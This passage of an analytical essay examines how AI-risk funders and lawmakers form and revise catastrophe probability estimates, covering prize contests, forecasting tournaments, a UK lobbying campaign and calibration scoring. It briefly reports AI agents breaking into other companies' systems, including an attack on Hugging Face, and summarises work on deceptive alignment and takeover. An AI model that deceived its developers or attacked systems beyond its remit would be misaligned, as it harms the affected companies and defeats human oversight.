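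Owen Cotton-Barratt, another reader, defended paying mainly for large changes. Suppose a funder splits its budget evenly between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI because it thinks they are equally likely. If it moves to a 51/49 split, it redirects about 1% of its budget and spends that money about 1% better. A shift ten times as large redirects ten times as much money and improves the use of each redirected dollar by ten times as much, so it is worth about 100 times as much. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be far more valuable, but thought it safer to reward people for providing information than for changing minds.

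Beckstead had conceded in the announcement that the prizes might encourage people to hold views different from his. He thought this hard to avoid, because only information that changed the fund's beliefs would change its decisions. One reader replied that an essay that made the fund more confident in its existing estimate could also change its decisions, because the fund might spend faster if it no longer expected to learn much by waiting. Beckstead called this reasonable, but said that a prize for such essays would complicate the contest, and that seeing the best case for a very different view would do the most to make his own more robust.

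Guy Raveh found it "kinda weird and unproductive" to spend so much on changing one person's views, when the fund could have rewarded arguments that persuade many people. The organisers had already explained in the announcement that they focused on their own probabilities because they would learn the most that way, and that they did not expect anyone else to treat their judgements as authoritative. This focus makes sense if the aim is to improve one funder's grants. But the footnote weakens the defence, because colleagues and donors also influenced the grants, and an essay could change Beckstead's estimate without changing theirs.

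Several readers also noticed that the fund had said it might be focusing on entirely the wrong aspects of AI, yet offered no main prize for showing this. Michael Dickens thought it would be easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of making AI safe by a factor of ten than to lower its probability estimate from 15% to 1.5%, and that either change would have the same effect on the value of a grant. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment, and that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge cleanly.

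### The contest ends early

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, six weeks before the contest deadline, so the fund never had to judge whether anyone had crossed a threshold. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, which said that the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees for the difficult position this left them in. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

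By then people had published substantial work. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists essays on both sides, including one that predicted strong general AI soon and one by Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, that gave counterarguments to the case for existential risk. Open Philanthropy (2022) did not want this effort to go to waste, so it announced its own contest, open to anything published since the day the Future Fund announced its prizes.

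### Open Philanthropy's version

Schukraft and Favaloro launched the new contest in March 2023, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Several of the new rules addressed problems readers had raised the year before.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
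| Estimates to change | Beckstead's | Those of an anonymous staff panel |
| Largest prize | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Total prizes | At least $195,000 | $225,000 |
| Test for the main prizes | An estimate crosses a threshold | The entry informs the judges more than its rivals |
| Reading | No promise to read every entry | Blind screening of every entry |
| Period for new work | Three months | About eight months |
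| Independent check | Superforecasters | None |

Open Philanthropy listed three ways an essay could inform a judge. It could change the judge's central estimate. It could change the shape of the probability distribution. For example, a judge might keep a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 but move most of that probability to the years before 2030. Or it could clarify a concept or identify a crux, helping the judge see what research would be worth doing next. Changes to a judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or its dangers counted for 67% of the score, and clearer concepts for 33%.

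The organisers kept the panel anonymous so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. The panel's members came from the teams for global health and for the long-term future. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe.

These ranges are very wide by the Future Fund's standards. In odds, the most worried judge's 50% is 19 times the least worried judge's 5%, a larger difference than the factor of 17 for which the Future Fund would have paid $1.5 million. The judges' lowest and highest probabilities of AGI by 2043 were exactly the two thresholds at which the Future Fund expected to rethink its grants. If those thresholds were about right, Open Philanthropy could have learned a lot by having its own judges argue with one another.

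An entrant couldn't know any particular judge's probability estimate. An argument strong enough to triple the odds would move one judge from 50% to 75%, but another from 5% to only 14%. Anonymity also meant that outsiders couldn't check later whether a judge had changed their mind.

### Six sceptical winners

Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest had received 135 entries and had six winners, with a separate prize for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The $225,000 prize pool came to an average of about $1,700 per entry, which is probably too little to attract the busy, dismissive experts Beckstead had hoped to attract with $1.5 million.

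One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument about interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon, so either belief should push up long-term interest rates. Because those rates were low, the three economists concluded that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

Quintin Pope won the other first prize for attacking an analogy with human evolution. Some pessimists think that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the methods that keep it safe, much as human abilities grew rapidly after millions of years of slow change. Pope argued that humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on what they had learned in a lifetime, most of which had previously been lost at death. He argued that AI training has no comparable obstacle to remove, so the analogy gives no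 reason to expect a sudden jump.

David Wheaton, who won a second prize, put the chance of "deceptive alignment" below 1% by default. In deceptive alignment, an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. Wheaton thought a system would probably learn what its developers wanted before it formed the long-term goals that would make deception worthwhile. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won the other second prize, based estimates of catastrophe and takeover on classes of comparable events. Freitas-Groff had mentioned this idea in a comment on the Future Fund's announcement, so the cancelled contest may have helped prompt the work.

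Michael Cohen received a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's existence. The other third prize went to Bates, whose 1.6% estimate depended heavily on the choice of average.

All six essays gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later, and some readers assumed that Open Philanthropy now agreed. Schukraft replied in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. The contest had looked for the best challenges to the organisation's worldview, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than its staff. The announcement had said that the judges didn't endorse every argument and sometimes liked an essay because it clearly stated a conclusion they rejected.

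Two thirds of each entry's score depended on changing the judges' beliefs, but Open Philanthropy had promised to award six prizes even if the best entries changed them only slightly. Under the Future Fund's rules, such essays would probably not have won any of the $500,000 prizes. The day after the announcement, a reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate or identified a crux, and if so how. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the judges' estimates from before and after the contest. It could easily have asked each judge for a probability before and after reading each finalist, and reported the changes without naming the judges.

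Schukraft's explanation for the sceptical winners is incomplete. A judge whose own estimate was 5% or even 20% would also have found a strong case for 80% challenging. If half the serious entries had argued for more worry and the judges had been equally open to both sides, the probability of six sceptical winners would have been below 2%. If four fifths of the entries were sceptical, it would have been about 26%. Open Philanthropy did not publish the proportion of sceptical entries. The judges may also have found sceptical essays more novel, because they already knew the main arguments for concern from their colleagues' reports.

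In late 2025, a critic in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* offered a harsher explanation. The critic argued that the organisation wanted to appear open to challenge while rewarding only comfortable criticism, and that it paid for arguments that AGI was distant and risk low just as events were proving the opposite. The critic has a good point about timing, since AI has progressed far faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected. But five of the six essays were about the danger from AI, and rapid progress does not show that they were wrong. Only the essay on interest rates was mainly about when AGI would arrive.

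### Who should judge

The philosopher David Thorstad had asked the Future Fund to add judges who worried less about AI than most people in effective altruism, the movement both funders came from. When the second contest opened, he also asked Open Philanthropy for a broader panel. He argued that its staff held strong and unusual views about AI, and that the results would be more credible if the judges better represented the field.

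Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with a similar worldview to Open Philanthropy's staff, and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style. The organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them because the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent the organisation's point of view. He said he was also working on an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed about AI risk.

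A commenter called Larks supported him with the example of a panel that included a social conservative. An entrant might win by appealing to her with arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, and the organisation would then have paid for an essay that taught it nothing. Larks thought concerns about diversity would be better addressed by hiring a wider range of staff and seeking a wider range of entrants.

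Thorstad replied that an argument Open Philanthropy finds compelling is not necessarily compelling. Social scientists have found that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they talk, especially when members choose to join and talk mostly online. A contest judged by such a group would probably confirm what the group already believed. He thought a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put one or two of its own staff on a panel made up mainly of leading researchers and people from industry, give entrants at least six months, and not discourage them from writing more than 5,000 words.

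David Mathers went further, arguing that Open Philanthropy could commit itself to acting on the judgement of a diverse group instead of its own opinion. If that group was more likely to be right, the staff's views shouldn't be setting policy, so it would be irrelevant that the contest was meant to update those views.

The two sides wanted the contest to serve different purposes. Larks was right that only the staff can report which essay changed their minds. But if all the judges share a mistaken assumption, they may reject the essay that exposes it, and their verdict won't show the error. Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested leaving this contest as it was and holding a second one to look for a wider consensus.

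The Future Fund's design had already combined the two. Its own staff would have awarded the main prizes, while the superforecasters could have rewarded an essay that persuaded them but not the fund. Such a disagreement would have shown the fund which argument to look at again. Superforecasters as a group tend to give much lower estimates of AI risk than the people who fund work on it, so they would not have been neutral judges. Publishing each panel's starting estimates would have let readers take that into account.

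### What funders have published since

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, does not appear to have updated the ranges it published in 2023. Schukraft warned at the time against treating the organisation as having a single view. The closest thing to a recent estimate is in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026), which George Rosenfeld, the funder's deputy director for global catastrophic risks, wrote to friends and family. He wrote that humanity would "more likely than not" avoid the most catastrophic outcomes, but he still called the risks frighteningly high and thought a sensible world would be coordinating to slow down.

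That puts his estimate below 50%, but both 5% and 45% are consistent with the letter. It is also unclear what the estimate covers. Rosenfeld had listed catastrophic misuse of AI, extreme concentration of power and takeover by AI systems as dangers. If each had an independent 25% chance, humanity would probably avoid each one but would have only a 42% chance of avoiding all three. He quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees a 25% chance of things going very badly, but he didn't adopt that figure as his own. On timing, he reported his former colleague Ajeya Cotra's view that AI might surpass the best human experts at any computer-based task by the early 2030s.

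Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In the 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy's record, someone who appears to be Karnofsky replied that the top of such a range would now be lower, perhaps around 50%. This is closer to a numerical estimate than anything in Rosenfeld's letter, but Karnofsky no longer speaks for the funder.

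The Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants, has published a policy position without a probability estimate. Its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely would make sense whether the institute put the risk at 5% or 90%. Other large funders may have given figures in interviews or talks, but nobody seems to have collected them as the trackers do for Congress.

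A funder's published estimate may not be the one that guides its spending. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had based its spending on two mistaken beliefs, that AGI was about 30 years away and that the risk of ruin was below 10%. He cited Cotra's 2020 forecast and Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, and asked insiders for evidence against his account. One person familiar with the organisation replied that many staff had held more pessimistic views. This person had the impression that most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AGI and higher risk, partly because staff thought they could achieve more in them.

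Yudkowsky also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI should address roughly Cotra's and Carlsmith's premises if it wanted a grant. When a funder publishes an estimate, applicants may write proposals that agree with it, which makes honest criticism harder to find. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took early AGI seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared saying so openly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous.

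## Whether estimates and arguments change decision-makers' minds

A funder that pays for criticism is testing whether arguments can change its own estimate. A campaigner who briefs a legislator usually wants a vote or a signature, and may cite other people's fears to get it. Estimates and decisions can change independently. An argument might raise an official's estimate from 1% to 5% without changing any decision, and a legislator might back a bill because famous scientists are worried, without ever estimating the risk.

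Researchers have measured how arguments affect estimates of AI risk, though mostly among people who don't make policy. The evidence on whether other people's estimates affect policy comes mainly from a British lobbying campaign and the reaction to two warnings in September 2026.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to give people who disagreed the time and a financial incentive to persuade one another. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. They worked on 59 questions from June to October. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or specialists. The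 organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for a second debate, and everyone made forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project.

Forecasters could not be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so most of the tournament's prize money rewarded other things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists prizes for arguments that persuaded other participants, for correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing other participants' answers.

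The two sides still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors), and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. When the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their estimates. Yet according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given even lower odds than the experts to the progress AI soon made on three benchmarks.

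Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread persuasion across too many questions by asking everyone to focus on at least 15. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, and who became less sure of this after McCluskey recommended a researcher's work on it. He had not prepared an answer for the many superforecasters who thought recent progress in AI was mostly hype. Another participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

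A better format would probably not have closed the gap. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration discussed only AI and spoke to their opponents directly, but barely changed their estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

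Karger and colleagues suggest that participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could embarrass them with the outcome for decades. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. A more charitable explanation is that someone can, without contradiction, expect little danger by 2030 and a great deal by 2100.

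The same people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That is a serious mistake for anyone trying to persuade. A briefer who assumes that a senator's estimate is 10%, when it is actually 0.1%, may go straight to policy options before the senator has heard a convincing reason to worry.

### An evening at Harvard

Most legislators know much less about AI risk than the tournament's participants did, so a study of a general audience may be a better guide to how legislators would respond. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that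 language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares report these ranges as their midpoints, 50% and 70%.

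The median makes the change look larger than it was, because the ranges are so wide that a few people changing range can move it by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
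|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and no self-described expert raised theirs. Only two experts lowered theirs, which is too few to show that such talks make experts less worried. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, whereas Field found that the AI researchers who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The results may differ because newcomers who come to an evening talk about a book with that title are probably worried already.

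Attendance was voluntary, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. There was no control group, so the study can't show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. An hour's discussion of AI with a different speaker might have had a similar effect. Some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Respondents rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when someone shaken by the talk might have decided they had known very little. There was also no follow-up survey a month later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

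Respondents also became more confident, especially newcomers, and those whose estimates changed tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as evidence that respondents genuinely updated their beliefs. But this pattern doesn't show that the new estimates were better, because a misleading talk by a skilled speaker could also produce it.

The survey would also need finer ranges for use with officials. Its lowest range was "under 5%", so it would show no change for someone whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 4%, a roughly 40-fold increase in odds. Most of the AI Risk Barometer's respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, so many officials could change their minds considerably without leaving that range.

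### Showing people the experts' number

The most direct way to test whether estimates persuade is to show them to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. No published experiment appears to have done this with officials. The closest is an informal experiment by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It showed members of the public various arguments that AI is dangerous, along with a control argument, and measured how their estimates changed.

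The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of doom. This surprised the researchers, because people constantly use it in public to justify their concern. Readers' ratings of how compelling each argument was did little to explain the result, since every argument, including the control, averaged between 2 and 3.

A reader commenting on the experiment offered an explanation. People read in the argument that experts put the chance of human extinction at around 5%, so anyone who had started above 5% had a reason to lower their estimate. The reader also wondered how people would respond to the opinion of one well-known scientist with a more extreme view.

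If this explanation is right, the effect of hearing a number depends on the listener's initial estimate, and an average can hide that effect. Suppose eight members of a committee put the risk at 1% and two put it at 40%. A witness says 10%, and everyone moves halfway towards that figure. The eight rise to 5.5% and the two fall to 25%. All ten have changed their estimates substantially, but the committee's mean has risen only from 8.8% to 9.4%.

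Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is one of the few people who published an estimate both before and after seeing other people's. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% because of the tournament's much lower figures, which cut his odds by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He would have lowered it further if he had not read McCluskey's account of the sceptics' reasons, because he found those reasons weak.

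Karger also said in the same interview that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives a risk. This is one researcher's judgement, but an experiment could test it by giving some officials only an estimate and others the estimate with the reasons for it.

The way a number is written may matter too. In the discussion of the tournament's results, one reader thought that "0.1%" sounds low and the equivalent "1 in 1,000" sounds high, while another had the opposite intuition. Representative Don Beyer used the "1 in 1,000" form when he argued that Congress couldn't ignore even a chance that small. A survey could easily test whether the wording matters by showing each version to half of a group and asking whether the government should act.

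### From cold emails to a bill in Parliament

ControlAI's UK campaign measures support by signatures. Its staff contact parliamentarians they don't know, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and to take action in Parliament. According to an evaluation co-written by lgonza, a member of the group Torchbearer Community, about three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings between December 2024 and 5 May 2026. The campaign gained 125 signatories in that time, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

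Of the politicians who attended a meeting and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would give only about 78 signatures, so a large share of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or before a meeting began. The rate also covers only politicians who accepted an invitation, who were probably more open to the message than those who ignored it.

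A parliamentarian who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% could sign ControlAI's statement in good conscience, because signing doesn't require any particular estimate. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs, then asserts that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation. The campaign's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, likewise opens with what top experts say and compares the danger to nuclear war. The campaign therefore provides some evidence about whether prominent names influence parliamentarians, but almost none about whether probability estimates do.

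Supporters' reasons also vary. Interviewed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, spoke of an existential threat. She also complained that the UK relies completely on American and Chinese AI models, and wanted serious investment in British ones. Someone who joined mainly for the second reason would not leave because a new study halved the estimated risk of extinction.

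The campaign has had visible results in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026).

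The government has not been persuaded. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which Parliament had scheduled for 13 November, and the government had also rejected an emergency off switch.

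Ministers may have heard little of ControlAI's case. The evaluation counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, but the campaign had mostly briefed backbenchers, and a private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support.

The evaluation rates ControlAI's recruitment as among the fastest of nine British campaigns, but this depends on whether peers are counted as well as MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, or roughly seven a month. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses, so it gained about 46 MPs in 16 months, or three a month. However, the People's Pledge had a familiar cause with 61% public support, while hardly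 any politicians had discussed superintelligence when ControlAI began.

The evaluators disclose their connections to ControlAI. Some of its staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and the evaluators let ControlAI comment on a draft. They also write that it largely remains to be seen whether parliamentary support will lead to enacted policy. They plan to study other organisations that use the same method, to separate its effect from ControlAI's skill in applying it. Even that would not separate the effect of the briefings from that of the news. Sobel introduced his bill after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and some MPs might have supported a ban without meeting ControlAI.

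### Two warnings in September 2026

On 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at the company for four months and gave up his equity when he left. The next day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

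Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote more cautiously that AI needed to flourish and that policymaking should be prudent.

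The people who controlled the agenda reacted much less. Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency, with only four days of business left before the midterm elections. The Indian Express reported that President Trump said on 10 September he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction but worried about falling behind China. He had previously supported kill switches for AI, so a politician can favour a safety measure while dismissing the danger its strongest supporters fear.

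One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would save their staff from learning about AI in depth. A tracker that counted support for the committee as concern about extinction would have misclassified this member.

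Other causes seem to have mattered more to the reaction than Hubinger's number. None of the lawmakers quoted in these reports, or in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, mentioned 10%. The figure also wasn't unusually high. Hubinger's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already spoken of a 25% chance of things going very badly, though that covers more than extinction. And ">10%" is only a lower limit, so Hubinger's central estimate could be 11% or 60%.

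The messengers probably mattered more. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Coxon had also made a sacrifice by speaking out, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. But the attention to Coxon himself also worked against him. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether he had coordinated with groups that campaign on AI risk and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

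Incidents also prompted some of the response. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. Some legislation was also well under way. In July, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said that a bill he was preparing would address catastrophic risks, and six House members had proposed independent security audits. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published on the day of Coxon's post, already described efforts in both countries. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, says the group had spent months sharing a draft ban with congressional offices.

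The British reaction was similar. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked in the Commons on 9 September about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's testing institute. Burnham acknowledged risks to national security and said that AI could also help to reduce them. Darren Jones, a former minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence and argued that governments had to step in whether the warnings were genuine or "marketing hype", so his argument did not depend on the size of Hubinger's estimate.

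### Turning such episodes into measurements

Karger observed that people who debate policy on existential risk rarely state the belief they start from. If members of Congress had recorded their estimates and cruxes in June 2026, the events of that summer would have been a useful test of whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. A senator might have written down an estimate of 2%, and said that she would move to 10% if an AI system escaped from a test and attacked a real company, but that an employee's resignation would make no difference. OpenAI disclosed such an attack in July and Coxon resigned in September, so her estimate should have risen to 10% in July and stayed there in September.

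An interviewer who returned in August and again in late September could have separated the effect of the attack from the effect of the warnings. If the senator said 10% both times, the attack had changed her mind. If she said 2% in August and 10% in September, she had misjudged her own cruxes, and the warnings had probably affected her more than she expected. The interviewer should also ask each time which measures she would support, because her votes might change before her estimate does, or even if her estimate stays the same.

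The Barometer, which closed just before OpenAI's disclosure, came close to providing such a record for security professionals. A repeat survey would need a confidential way to match each person's answers across the two rounds. It could no longer separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the warnings, because nobody surveyed the respondents in August.

Campaigners can measure their own effect by randomly choosing whom to brief first. Suppose 60 parliamentarians agree to a briefing and give an estimate in advance. ControlAI briefs 30 of them in January and the other 30 in April, and asks everyone again in March. Both groups start at a median of 1%. By March, the median is 5% in the first group and 3% in the second, which has only followed the news. The news has roughly tripled the second group's odds, while the first group's odds have risen about fivefold, so the briefing multiplied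 the odds by a further 1.7. Without the second group, ControlAI would have attributed the whole increase to its briefing.

Separating the effect of the number from the effect of the messenger requires more people. A researcher could write four versions of a one-page warning, two attributed to an AI company's scientist and two to a campaigner. In each pair, one version would include the estimate "more than 10% within a decade" and the other would describe the danger only as serious. With 200 readers, 100 would see the number. If about half of all readers supported a bill, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between those who saw the number and those who didn't, so the experiment would miss a modest effect. The surveys of US local officials reached about 500 people, and a sample that size would reduce the gap chance could produce to about nine points.

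Economists already keep records of this kind. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly collected predictions of US inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so anyone studying a sudden shock can look up what forecasters expected beforehand.

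## Testing calibration, and the objection that the numbers are too unreliable

Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe the way economists can check a forecast of inflation or unemployment, against government figures published within months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should therefore not rely on such estimates. The best available test is to score the same kinds of people on questions that have already been answered.

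### The Brier score

Suppose an adviser makes ten predictions about AI for the coming year and gives each an 80% chance. If eight come true, she is well calibrated on this small sample. If only five do, she was probably overconfident, though luck matters too. A perfectly calibrated adviser would see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time.

The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging squared errors. The scorer counts each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

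Brier score = [(*p₁* − *o₁*)² + … + (*pₙ* − *oₙ*)²] / *n*

where *p* is the forecast and *o* the outcome. Lower scores are better. With eight predictions right, the adviser scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. With five right she scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time.

Calibration alone doesn't produce a very good score. A colleague who gave 95% to the eight predictions that came true and 5% to the two that failed would score 0.0025, because he could tell which ones were likely to fail.

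### Scoring 5% against 50%

Suppose one official puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 50%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 50%, so the outcome favours the first official's estimate by a factor of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then give the first about a 66% chance of having had the better estimate. This is slightly weaker evidence than a single coin toss landing heads, which favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 2.

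Even this evidence accumulates slowly. If both officials spread the risk evenly over the years to 2100, a decade without extinction favours the first official's estimate by a factor of only 1.09.

If AI does kill everyone, the outcome favours the second official's estimate by a factor of ten, but nobody will be alive to compare the two. Anyone who can compare them will therefore find that the lower one did better, even if 50% was right. A catastrophe that killed 10 million people, as in the Barometer's question, would leave many survivors to score the forecasts, but the scores would come too late to help prevent it.

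### The tournament's forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the answers to 38 short-range questions from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Four were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than most forecasters expected on all four. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

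| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so they were not independent. Treating them as independent would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but the true factor is probably nearer to the two to four that each outcome gives alone. A century without extinction would provide a factor of 1.9. Three years of waiting for test results therefore distinguished the two groups at least as well as 75 years of waiting for a catastrophe would distinguish the two officials.

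The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts had expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their success in forecasting AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

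Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending existing trends.

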